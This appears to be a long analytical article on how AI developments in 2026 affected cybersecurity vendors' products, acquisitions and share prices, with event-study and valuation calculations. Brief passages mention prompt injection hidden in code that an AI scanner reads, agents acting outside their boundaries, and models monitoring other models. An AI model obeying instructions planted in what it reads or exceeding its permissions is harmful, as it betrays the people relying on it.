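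Faster attacks make the problem harder to fix. After the outage, CrowdStrike said it would release such updates in stages, so that a fault would show up on a few machines before reaching the rest. But if an update protects against a new exploit, the machines that receive it last stay exposed for longer. A two-day delay added little risk when attackers needed weeks to write an exploit, but it may add a good deal if they need only one day.

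Arora cites the danger of hasty changes to sell Palo Alto's products. Alspach reports that Arora blamed many of the recent outages partly on rushed patching, without naming any, and expected large volumes of patches for at least 18 months. Palo Alto sells "virtual patching", which blocks attempts to exploit a flaw while a company's staff prepare the real patch. This could spare customers some rushed work, but the blocking rules are also urgent changes from a supplier and can go wrong.

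### Buying the missing parts

Vendors have been building platforms by buying other companies, so customers can end up with a single supplier even if they did not want one. Palo Alto paid $25 billion for CyberArk and renamed the business Idira. Arora expects AI agents to increase demand for Idira because each agent needs its own account and permissions. Idira's revenue grew by 23% in the October quarter, slightly faster than the 21% that 金融界 gives for the year to July, calculated as if Palo Alto had owned the business throughout. Any boost from agents has therefore been small so far.

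On 18 November Palo Alto also agreed to pay $4.5 billion in shares for Applied Compute, a start-up that three former OpenAI researchers founded in 2025. The start-up helps companies train open models on their own data and run them. *Palo Alto Networks bets $4.5B on AI startup Applied Compute* (Riley, 2026) reports that investors had valued it at $3.25 billion earlier that month, when it had just over $100 million in annualised recurring revenue (ARR). Palo Alto expects to complete the purchase between February and April 2027 if competition authorities allow it, and Golechha expects the business to bring in more than $1 billion of ARR by the 2029 financial year.

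Arora justifies buying Applied Compute, which isn't a conventional security company, by arguing that nobody can supervise an AI application without knowing how it should behave, and that the people who train it are best placed to know. Palo Alto would therefore train a company's model and a second model to watch it, though the team's blind spots could end up in both. Arora also wants revenue each time customers use AI models, and said this business could be bigger than everything Palo Alto does today. The purchase is a bet on companies using more AI, so it would make sense even if AI-driven attacks levelled off.

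CrowdStrike's agreed purchase of Zscaler is almost ten times as large. The companies announced the deal on 23 November and valued it at about $43.9 billion. Zscaler's shareholders would receive 1.135 CrowdStrike shares for each of their own, worth about 34% more than Zscaler's previous closing price, according to *CrowdStrike To Acquire Zscaler In $43.9B Blockbuster Cybersecurity Deal* (Alspach, 2026). The deal would be the largest purchase of a company that sells only security, ahead of Google's $32 billion purchase of Wiz.

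Both boards have approved the deal, but regulators and Zscaler's shareholders have not yet. The companies expect to close it between August 2027 and January 2028. CrowdStrike's ARR will then jump by billions of dollars without customers spending anything extra, just as Palo Alto's did after it bought CyberArk.

The technical case for CrowdStrike buying Zscaler is that CrowdStrike sees what an AI agent does on a device, while Zscaler controls what the agent can reach over the network. Security teams could examine both records together. The commercial case is at least as clear. Otto (2026) reports in *CrowdStrike agrees to buy Zscaler for $43.9 billion in network security expansion* that CrowdStrike plans to sell both sets of products under one contract, which would help it reach about 8,000 Zscaler customers that don't yet buy from it. Daniel Bernard, CrowdStrike's chief business officer,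 told Otto that the company wanted to be "the operating system of security" but was not telling customers that it was the only vendor they needed.

Some companies may have chosen CrowdStrike for their laptops and Zscaler for their network so that no single failure could disable both. After the merger, they would have to replace one of them to keep separate suppliers. How much risk the merger adds will depend on whether the products keep separate updates and administrator accounts. Kurtz has promised "a single control plane", which is convenient for customers but would also help an intruder who got into it.

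### Laboratories as suppliers, partners and rivals

Security vendors build some of their AI features on models from laboratories such as Anthropic and OpenAI. They also partner with the laboratories. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto were among the first companies to get access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Vendors also earn money when the laboratories win other customers, because a company that gives Claude access to its files may buy Falcon Guardian to monitor Claude.

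Since late 2025 the laboratories have also competed with some vendors. Google's CodeMender combines the company's Gemini model with older methods of analysing programs. OpenAI's equivalent, Aardvark, checks code in the automated pipeline developers use to test and release changes. Anthropic released Claude Code Security as a limited research preview on 20 February 2026.

Forrester compares this to what the large cloud companies did. Microsoft, for example, included its endpoint protection in licences that businesses were already buying, so specialists had to justify a separate bill. A laboratory can do the same with a customer that already pays for its programming agent. Its security tool only has to be good enough that the finance chief asks why the company is paying for two. Platform vendors such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto use this tactic against specialists, and the laboratories could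 use it against them.

Forrester doubts that Anthropic wants to take over the code security market. It thinks Anthropic mainly wants customers to trust the code Claude writes, so that they use Claude more. If so, companies that sell code scanners would still have reason to worry, because a rival that gives a product away to sell something else is harder to compete with than one that needs to profit from it.

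A laboratory can also limit what a vendor offers by charging more for its model or keeping its best model for itself. In July, an American model's safeguards hampered Hugging Face's defence, which showed how awkward it can be to depend on another company's model. That dependence is a practical argument for Palo Alto's purchase of Applied Compute, which would give Palo Alto more control over the models it uses.

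Customers seem willing to buy security tools from the laboratories. In BCG's survey, CISOs preferred the leading laboratories for AI-based security tools, followed closely by established platforms such as CrowdStrike and Microsoft. Start-ups and large cloud companies ranked far lower. But BCG surveyed them in March, when Claude Code Security was a month-old preview that few companies could use, so the answers probably reflect the laboratories' reputation for AI more than experience with their security products.

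### What Claude Code Security replaces

Older code scanners compare a program with a list of known mistakes. Claude Code Security tries to trace how the parts of a program interact and where data travels, so it can find flaws that match no pattern on the list. It then checks each finding in several stages to remove false alarms, rates the flaw's severity and its own confidence in the finding, and suggests a fix for a person to approve. Using Claude Opus 4.6, it reportedly found more than 500 vulnerabilities in open-source software that experts had overlooked, in some cases for decades.

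CSIS and Forrester agree that the most exposed products are scanners that check a company's own code, scanners that check the outside components it uses, and software that manages the results. CSIS names Veracode, Checkmarx, Snyk and Black Duck as companies whose main business could suffer severely.

| Product | Why Claude Code Security does or doesn't replace it |
|---|---|
| Code scanners | Does much of the same job |
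| Manual sorting of reported flaws | Does part of it, but people still approve repairs |
| Endpoint protection | Doesn't watch running machines or stop intruders |
| Identity management | Doesn't control who can log in |
| Cloud and network security | Doesn't check settings or filter traffic |

Even in code scanning, the replacement is only partial. A tool that reads only the code can't easily tell whether the live system's settings make a flaw harmless. The model may also report flaws that don't exist. Attackers can hide instructions in the code it reads, and CSIS cites research in which many defences stopped fewer than half of the more sophisticated attacks of this kind. Forrester says most companies don't know their older software well enough to let an AI system rewrite it. It expects customers to stop buying separate scanners as their programming tools begin to include scanning.

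CSIS considers the work of detecting and responding to intruders safe from Claude Code Security, and it is right about that product. Forrester is considering the plans of AI laboratories, which it expects to eventually automate the sorting and investigation of alarms. That would bring them into CrowdStrike's main business, and the success of their models in simulated networks during 2026 makes the forecast more plausible. But watching a customer's machines day and night also requires software on each one, which CrowdStrike already has.

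CSIS also expected vendors that test running programs, including Rapid7, to grow because of these tools. Rapid7 has since shrunk, but it is only one company and sells several products, so its decline isn't enough to show whether the forecast was wrong.

### Threat reports that also sell

Vendors know things about attacks that nobody else does, because their software runs on millions of machines and their staff investigate break-ins. They publish some of this knowledge in threat reports, which are both useful research and advertising. Palo Alto's work on the TuxBot botnet is mostly research, because it gave evidence that other specialists could check.

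Kurtz's recent figures are harder to check. In his December interview he said that almost half of the attacks CrowdStrike had tracked in the previous month were AI-assisted. *Almost Half of the Cyberattacks CrowdStrike Tracks Are Now AI-Assisted* (Thoelcke, 2026) notes that nobody has independently verified this. CrowdStrike is better placed to judge than the executives in BCG's survey, since it can examine the commands and programs an intruder used. But Kurtz did not say what counted as assistance, or whether the attacks were a fair sample. He gave the interview on *Mad Money*, a programme for investors, where he also praised CrowdStrike's growth, cash flow and margins.

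He also said that discovered vulnerabilities had risen from 4,000 to 17,000 in a year. Arora said critical flaws are coming out at nearly seven times last year's monthly average. The two men may be counting different kinds of flaw, and neither is counting attacks. Their figures are evidence of more patching work, so they support the case for Palo Alto's virtual patching better than they support the claim that intruders have become faster.

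Kurtz was more specific about a Chinese attack toolkit called Artx, which he said existed in 12,000 versions. The user describes a target in ordinary language, and the toolkit's agents carry out the attack. CyberScoop, which Otto edits, has reported that a China-backed group used what appears to be the same tool to compromise 140 sensitive targets in 11 days. If the report holds up and the agents chose most of the steps, this was a bigger AI-run campaign than the one Anthropic disclosed in 2025, which had about 30 targets. A documented campaign like this is better evidence that attacks are getting faster than an undefined percentage is.

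Responding to the surge in emergencies is not very profitable in itself. CrowdStrike's gross margin on professional services, which include incident response, fell from 24% to 16%, even though customers without a contract had to wait for help. Services bring in only about 5% of its revenue. A vendor earns more if the victim later buys a subscription, so it has a reason to publicise attacks even when it loses money responding to them.

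### Whether the AI features work

BCG, which warned that many vendors overpromise on AI, reports that established ones are asking customers to pay more for AI features. Vendors mostly answer such complaints by pointing to sales. In August Kurtz said that CrowdStrike's growth since Mythos was "not measured by meetings or calls, but measured by ARR" (annual recurring revenue), according to Alspach (2026), in *CrowdStrike Is 'Cybersecurity's Infrastructure Layer' For AI Era*. That growth suggests that customers are more than curious, but it doesn't show that the products work, since buyers can rarely tell whether they do.

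BCG's survey offers a little evidence that some of the newer protections help. Companies that had adopted more controls for their own AI, such as detection of malicious instructions, were far less likely to report serious harm from exploited AI flaws or from employees' unapproved use of AI. But companies that buy these controls early are probably better run in other ways. The companies also reported the harm themselves, and one that has just paid for protection may be reluctant to say it failed.

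Independent laboratories test security products. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, runs the best-known public tests of endpoint protection. Its staff imitate the methods of real attackers and publish what each product detected or blocked. Taking part is voluntary, and Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks did not take part in the 2025 round. These tests can show whether a product catches familiar methods, but they don't compare the same product with its AI features on and off, so customers can't use them to judge whether the features are worth the extra money.

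The AI Security Institute's simulated networks, which currently have no defenders, could provide a better test. Testers could install one vendor's platform on one copy of a network, a mixture of specialists' products on another and nothing on a third, then have the same AI model attack each copy many times. They could count how often the defences stopped the attack and how often they disrupted harmless work, and repeat the test with the products' AI features turned off. Neither Palo Alto nor CrowdStrike has published results of this kind, so the claim that platforms are better at stopping fast attacks still rests mainly on statements by the companies that sell them.

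## What investors expect of security companies

In the spring of 2026, investors sold shares in security vendors because AI models had become good at finding software flaws. By the autumn, they were paying far more for the same shares, even though the models had improved further. Investors seem to have first expected AI to replace security products. If a model could find and repair the flaws in a program, companies would need fewer products to guard it, and the money would go to AI laboratories instead. Later, investors seem to have expected companies to buy more protection because AI would multiply attacks, or at least the fear of them.

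Both readings can be true of the same vendor, since an AI model might replace the vendor's code scanner and increase demand for its endpoint protection. A share price reflects only the net effect investors expect, so the 2026 price movements are better evidence of what investors believed than of which reading is right.

### The falls from February to April

Anthropic announced Claude Code Security, its tool for finding flaws in code, at 1 p.m. New York time on Friday 20 February. Security shares began falling within minutes, according to Benzinga's *Cybersecurity Stocks Are Cratering On AI Threat* (2026). CrowdStrike closed down almost 8% and Cloudflare just over 8%, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cybersecurity stocks drop after Anthropic debuts Claude Code Security* (2026). JFrog, which helps programmers manage the components of their software, lost nearly 25%. The following Monday, CrowdStrike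 and Zscaler each fell about another 11%, Fortinet and Okta about 6%, and Palo Alto Networks about 3%, according to CSIS.

The launch almost certainly set off the selling, given how close the timing was. JFrog's loss also fits the replacement explanation, because the new tool does something close to JFrog's own business. Forrester called that loss the clearest signal in a market shock that was "both accurate and overreaching".

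Competition from Claude Code Security explains the other falls less well. CrowdStrike and SentinelOne both sell endpoint protection, which the tool doesn't provide. Between the announcement and 24 February, CrowdStrike's shares fell nearly 17% and SentinelOne's fell 6%. If investors had been comparing products, the two should have fallen by similar amounts. According to OpsMatters' *Claude Code Security Launch Triggers Cybersecurity Industry Reassessment*, the bank Barclays called the sell-off "incongruent" because the tool would not compete directly with CrowdStrike, Cloudflare or Palo Alto. The fund manager T. Rowe Price, however, saw an inflection point for technology companies.

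Security shares fell again on 27 March, when Anthropic accidentally leaked details of Claude Mythos. Hargreaves Lansdown's *US cybersecurity stocks slide as Anthropic accidentally leaks details* reported losses that afternoon of 5.4% for CrowdStrike, 5.5% for Palo Alto and 8.3% for Tenable, which sells vulnerability management. But *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble* (Kumaresan, 2026) reported the same day that the investment bank Stephens said AI like Mythos might increase threats rather than reduce the need for security.

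Investors seemed to agree with Stephens for a day or so in April. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and named CrowdStrike and Palo Alto as partners in Project Glasswing. CrowdStrike rose 6.2% and Palo Alto nearly 5%, according to Inshorts' *CrowdStrike, Palo Alto jump on Anthropic AI partnership* (2026). On 9 April CrowdStrike fell 7.5%, Palo Alto 3.9% and Zscaler 11.4%, although the main stock indexes rose. CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* cited reports attributing the falls to the same Mythos announcement. The next day CrowdStrike and Palo Alto were each down about another 7% during trading, according to the broker XTB (2026).

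Nothing important about Mythos had changed between the gain and the losses. Investors probably needed time to read Anthropic's long technical account, or changed their minds when they saw others selling.

### The recovery and the October peak

*When AI Speaks, Do Cyber Stocks Listen?* (Privette, 2026) compares the share prices of 13 listed security vendors through the year with the AI laboratories' announcements.

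| Change since 2 January 2026 | 13 security vendors | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| End of March | −19.8% | −4.8% |
| April low | −25.6% | |
| End of September | +74.0% | +11.6% |
| 2 November | +64.4% | +10.0% |

The vendors' shares recovered in the weeks after the April low and were above their January level by midyear. Privette thinks investors misread the situation in April, because finding a flaw is now perhaps the easiest part of the job. The laboratories were also helping people write more software than ever, which left more to protect.

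Most of the 64.4% gain came from two companies, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto, which contributed 47.4 percentage points. The other eleven vendors together contributed 17. The basket holds the same number of shares in each vendor, so a vendor with a $400 share price counts ten times as much as one with a $40 share price.

News from Anthropic sent security shares down in February. In late August, CrowdStrike reported what it called its best quarter ever, and other security shares rose with its own. *CrowdStrike Just Lit a Fire Under Cybersecurity Stocks* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that by 28 August Palo Alto's shares had reached $371.59, up 18% in a month and 102% since the start of the year. Castellano (2026), in *7 Cybersecurity Stocks Riding the AI Security Boom*, attributed a further rise in September to warnings from Anthropic and OpenAI about agents acting outside their boundaries, after the laboratories'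 models had broken into real companies.

By 12 October, CrowdStrike's shares had risen 124% for the year and Fortinet's 142% (Moadel, 2026). Palo Alto's closing price peaked in October. By 18 November, it was 20.7% below that peak but still up 86% for the year, according to MarketWatch.

### Separating a share from the market

A security share can rise on the day of an attack simply because all shares rose. Economists deal with this problem by means of an event study, which estimates how a share normally moves with the market and subtracts that from what it actually did. The remainder is the abnormal return:

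abnormal return = R − (α + β × Rₘ).

R is the share's return on the day and Rₘ is the market's. β is the share's usual percentage move when the market moves by 1%, and α is its average daily return when the market doesn't move. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) recommends estimating both from about a year of daily returns, ending two trading days before the event, so that the event doesn't affect the estimates.

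On 15 September 2026 CrowdStrike was up by about 3% in the afternoon, as Moadel (2026), in *CrowdStrike Advances 3%*, reported, while the S&P 500 fell by 0.44%. Assume for simplicity that α is zero and β is 1.2, a plausible value for a large software company. CrowdStrike would then normally have lost 1.2 × 0.44% = 0.53%, so its abnormal return was

3% − (−0.53%) ≈ 3.5%.

The exact value of β hardly matters when the market moves so little in a day. The result is 3.4% with a β of 0.8 and 3.9% with a β of 2.0.

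A 3.5% rise is large only if the share usually moves much less on days without news. If its abnormal returns on those days have a standard deviation of 2.5%, a move at least this large, up or down, happens about one day in six, so a single such day proves very little. Event studies get their power from averaging over many events, because random movements tend to cancel out and leave any real effect. Moadel also connected the rise to what AI agents will require of corporate networks, which is demand for protecting customers' own AI rather than for defence against criminals.

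Subtracting the market's return can reverse the sign of a company's return. When Cisco agreed to buy Splunk, a maker of security and monitoring software, in 2023, CrowdStrike's shares fell by 0.8%. *Can Language Models Identify Shadow Trading Targets?* (2026) calculates an abnormal return of +0.7%, because the market had fallen by about 1.5%. The calculation subtracts the same market return from every company's return, which assumes that β is 1 for all of them.

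The method has a weakness in a year like 2026. A share that doubles over 250 trading days gains about 0.28% on an average day, and a regression will put much of that gain into α. The method then treats the rally as normal and subtracts about 1.4% from the return over a five-day window, even though that 1.4% may itself have been a response to AI news.

The length of the window can matter more than any of this. CrowdStrike gained 6.2% in a one-day window for the Mythos announcement, but the result becomes a loss of about 2% if the window includes 9 April, and about 9% if it also includes 10 April. (These sums leave out 8 April and don't subtract the market's return.) A longer window captures investors' second thoughts but also lets in other news. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) advises choosing a window short enough to contain no other important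 news. It also warns that the method measures the cost the market expects, not the actual cost. Similarly, a vendor's abnormal gain after an attack shows that investors expect more sales, which may never arrive.

The choice of events can also bias the result. Headlines such as "security shares fall after AI launch" appear only when the shares fell. OpenAI announced Aardvark, a tool much like Claude Code Security, about four months before Anthropic's launch, and a fair study would have to include it regardless of how the shares moved that day. Researchers would need to list every relevant announcement before looking at the prices.

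### What event studies have found

The classic evidence that attacks benefit security vendors is *The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2004). Companies that announced a breach lost an average of 2.1% of their market value within two days, while companies that developed security technology had an average abnormal return of 1.36% over the same period. Investors apparently expected a breach at one company to make others buy protection.

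This supports the demand explanation, but the effect is small compared with the share price movements of 2026. Palo Alto would have needed about 46 such gains in a row to rise by 86%. The study also covers the early years of the commercial internet, when breaches were more surprising than they are now. Investors who already expect several serious attacks a month have less reason to buy when one happens.

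Kannan, Rees and Sridhar (2007), in *Market Reactions to Information Security Breach Announcements*, found no significant abnormal loss at breached companies, even when they divided the breaches by type, company and period. Later studies generally support the view that attacks reduce a victim's value, but they disagree about which attacks do so. The 2007 result doesn't contradict the finding that security vendors gain value after attacks, but it shows how much such findings depend on the sample.

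There seems to be no comparable published study of how AI announcements affect security vendors, and the nearest ones look at other companies. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, ranked companies by how closely their shares had followed growth in the use of AI models. When a leading laboratory released a model, the most exposed companies beat the least exposed by 1.7% over five days. The difference fell to 0.9% and was only weakly significant after the researchers allowed for other known influences on returns. Investors seem to revise valuations when a new model appears, but the exposed companies come from across the economy, and the study doesn't examine security companies separately.

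*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) examines three pieces of Anthropic news from early 2026, including one on 24 February, in the middle of the sell-off in security shares. It follows eight vendors that service banks' older computer systems, which AI agents might replace. Trading in their shares was about twice its normal volume, but their average abnormal return was close to zero. Trading was almost as heavy in a comparison group of seven other software and infrastructure companies. Investors can thus trade heavily on AI news without agreeing on what it means, although eight companies are too few to rule out a moderate effect on returns.

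### Other reasons the shares moved

Cybersecurity shares were already falling before Anthropic launched Claude Code Security in February. On the day of the launch, the Global X Cybersecurity ETF, a fund that holds shares across the sector, fell by as much as 3.8%, taking its loss for the year to 14%, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Slashdot's *Cyber Stocks Slide As Anthropic Unveils 'Claude Code Security'*. The fund had therefore lost about 11% before the launch. Investors had been selling shares in many kinds of software companies, and SiliconANGLE counted the launch as the second time that month that Anthropic had set off such a sell-off. The first followed the release of add-ons for office work, which had nothing to do with security.

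CrowdStrike fell by 7.5% on 9 April, but Snowflake, which stores and analyses companies' data, fell by 11.8%, and ServiceNow, which sells software for managing office tasks, fell by 7.9%. Both have some security business, but most customers use them for other reasons. Compared with their losses, CrowdStrike's looks like a rather mild effect of a general fear that AI will replace software, although a comparison with the S&P 500 alone makes it look as if investors had lost confidence in security companies in particular.

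The April gain is hard to attribute to Glasswing alone, because news of a ceasefire between the United States and Iran arrived overnight after the announcement and pushed shares of CrowdStrike and Palo Alto up further. The first 6.2% came before the ceasefire news and may well reflect Glasswing, but nobody can tell how much of the later gains came from the AI partnership and how much from the prospect of peace.

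In the autumn, security companies' shares fell several times for reasons unconnected with attackers. According to *Cybersecurity Stocks Slide as AI Financing Jitters Spread* (Moadel, 2026), Palo Alto fell 7%, SentinelOne 9% and Zscaler 6% on 16 October because investors were nervous about how AI companies would finance their spending. The technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 lost 1.57%. At a β of 1.2, the index's fall explains about two percentage points of Palo Alto's, leaving an abnormal return of about −5%. An event study would flag this return as unusual, but it could not show that the cause was financing rather than a change in the threat.

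Fortinet's results caused another fall in security shares on 29 October. The company beat expectations for the quarter but cut its forecast for service revenue. Fortinet fell 20%, Palo Alto 5% and CrowdStrike 4% (Moadel, *Fortinet Tumbles 20% as Service Revenue Forecast Cut Overshadows Beat*, 2026). A week later investors sold the software companies that had gained most from enthusiasm about AI. CrowdStrike fell 9% and Okta 10%, about as much as Palantir, which sells data analysis rather than security (Moadel, *Palantir Tumbles 10%, CrowdStrike Sinks 9%*, 2026).

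These falls came during and just after what incident responders called Black October. Between the end of September and 2 November, Privette's basket lost about 5.5% and the S&P 500 about 1.4%. If the number of attacks drove the shares from month to month, October should have been one of their best months. Investors may have already bought the shares in September in expectation of a wave of attacks, or may not have known how bad October was until the responders' figures came out in November. Either way, the number of attacks is a poor guide to when the shares will rise.

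Takeovers can also raise share prices. CrowdStrike's offer for Zscaler in November was well above the market price, which could lift Zscaler's shares whatever attackers do. Investors in other medium-sized vendors may also hope for an offer.

### How much of Palo Alto's rise came from sales

A share price is the company's sales per share multiplied by its revenue multiple. A rise in the price can therefore be split into growth in sales per share, which has already happened, and a change in the multiple, which mostly reflects what investors expect to happen:

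1 + price change = (1 + change in sales per share) × (1 + change in multiple).

Palo Alto's price rose by 86% between the start of the year and 18 November. Its latest quarterly revenue was 39% higher than a year earlier. If the number of shares had stayed the same, the multiple would have risen by

1.86 / 1.39 − 1 ≈ 34%.

But Palo Alto paid for part of its CyberArk purchase with new shares, so its sales are now divided among more shares. If the purchase and other new issues increased the number of shares by 15%, a rough estimate, sales per share grew by 1.39 / 1.15 − 1 ≈ 21%, and the multiple rose by 54%.

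Another estimate, which excludes acquisitions, gives nearly the same result. Without them, Palo Alto's revenue growth was probably around 18%, and the company would have issued few new shares. Sales per share therefore rose by about a fifth, and investors' higher expectations account for more than twice as much of the gain as that growth does.

Palo Alto's share price at the start of the year, calculated from Ehsan's figures, was about $184. That puts the price at about $343 on 18 November and about $432 at its October peak.

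| Palo Alto, change since the start of 2026 | Share price | Sales per share | Revenue multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| October peak | +135% | +20% | +96% |
| 18 November | +86% | +21% | +54% |

At the peak, investors were paying almost twice as much for each dollar of Palo Alto's sales as they had in January. The share price fell over the following weeks entirely because this multiple fell, while sales per share kept rising slightly.

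CrowdStrike's gains came even more from a rise in its multiple, which market commentators call a re-rating. When its shares were up 124% in October, its latest quarterly revenue was up 26%, so the multiple had risen by about 78%, before allowing for any new shares.

A vendor with a higher multiple can also increase its sales per share by using its stock to buy companies with lower multiples. Suppose a vendor has sales of $100 million and 100 million shares worth $20 each, so it is valued at 20 times sales. It buys a rival with sales of $50 million at 10 times sales, which costs $500 million, and pays with 25 million new shares. The combined company has sales of $150 million and 125 million shares, so sales per share rise 20%, from $1 to $1.20, without any customer spending more. Vendors with expensive shares therefore have a good reason to use them for acquisitions, and investors who count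 the result as growth may push the multiple even higher.

### What has to happen for the price to be right

The formula from the example of Larch, the invented vendor, gives an idea of what the higher multiple means. If the return investors require and the multiple they expect in five years have both stayed the same, a 54% rise in today's multiple requires yearly growth in sales per share to be higher by a factor of

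1.54^(1/5) ≈ 1.09.

Investors who expected growth of 15% a year in January would now have to expect about 25% a year until 2031. A fall in the required return from 10% to 8% would account for only about ten percentage points of the 54% rise.

Profits give a second check. Palo Alto forecasts adjusted earnings of $4.26 to $4.30 a share for the year to July 2027, so at $343 investors were paying about 80 times those earnings. Suppose they want 10% a year for ten years and receive no dividends. The price must then reach 2.59 times its present level. If by that time Palo Alto has become a mature company that trades at 25 times earnings, its earnings per share will have to be

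80 × 2.59 / 25 ≈ 8.3

times as large, which takes growth of about 24% a year for a decade. The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions.

| Price-to-earnings ratio in ten years | Growth needed for a 10% return | Growth needed for an 8% return |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 26% | 24% |
| 25 | 24% | 21% |
| 30 | 21% | 19% |
| 40 | 18% | 16% |

Growth of 24% a year would be hard to achieve in the security market alone. Palo Alto's expected revenue of about $14.5 billion is roughly 5% of Gartner's forecast for the market in 2027, and Gartner's figures imply market growth of about 11% a year to 2030. If the market kept growing at that rate for ten years and Palo Alto's revenue grew by 24% a year, its market share would triple to about 16%. Profits can also grow faster than sales, but if sales per share grew by 18% a year, the profit margin would have to widen by nearly 60% to make up the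 difference.

Optimists argue that Palo Alto's planned purchase of Applied Compute would take the company into a larger market than the one Gartner measures. Palo Alto's forecasts have also been too low. On 18 November it raised its revenue forecast for the year to about 2.6% above what analysts had expected, and CrowdStrike has more than doubled its forecast for growth in new subscriptions since last December. Optimists argue that companies that keep beating forecasts during a real change in demand deserve a higher multiple, because the official forecasts understate what they will earn.

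That argument explains some of the rise, but investors may already be relying on it. By August, Palo Alto had beaten analysts' estimates for six quarters in a row, yet its shares had fallen by an average of 3.7% on results days, and by 6% to 7% on each of the last three, because investors had expected even better results. At the end of August, analysts' average price target was $362, below the share price at the time.

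In November, by contrast, Palo Alto's shares gained 10% in regular trading on the 18th and another 9% after it published its results that evening. The new earnings forecast was only about 2.4% above analysts' expectations, so most of the evening's gain came from investors paying more for each dollar of expected profit. They may have concluded from one good quarter that the extra demand would last for years.

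Sceptics doubt that more flaws will lead to more harm, and therefore to more sales. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares the large American companies that had early access to Mythos with Chinese and Russian companies that did not. The companies with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, but the number that attackers exploited did not change. The study doesn't show whether customers installed the patches, and the wave of attacks in October may change the results. Still, the finding is what one would expect if AI were helping defenders find flaws first, which would weaken one of the best reasons to expect a lasting rise in demand.

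Sceptics can also accept that the danger is growing but doubt that every vendor will profit. Castellano wrote in September that investors had rushed to buy companies with very different odds of turning urgency into contracts and earnings. The year's sales support this, since CrowdStrike's revenue grew by more than a quarter while Rapid7's shrank. Anyone who buys the whole sector because of a frightening attack also buys vendors that are losing customers to platforms.

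When shares are this expensive, a small change in expected growth can move their price a lot. At the October peak, Palo Alto's shares cost about 103 times the earnings it was then forecasting. On the same assumptions (a 10% return and a final price-earnings ratio of 25), that price required earnings to grow about 27% a year for ten years, compared with 24% on 18 November. Investors had to lower their growth forecasts by only three percentage points a year for the shares to lose a fifth of their value, in weeks when attacks were at their worst.
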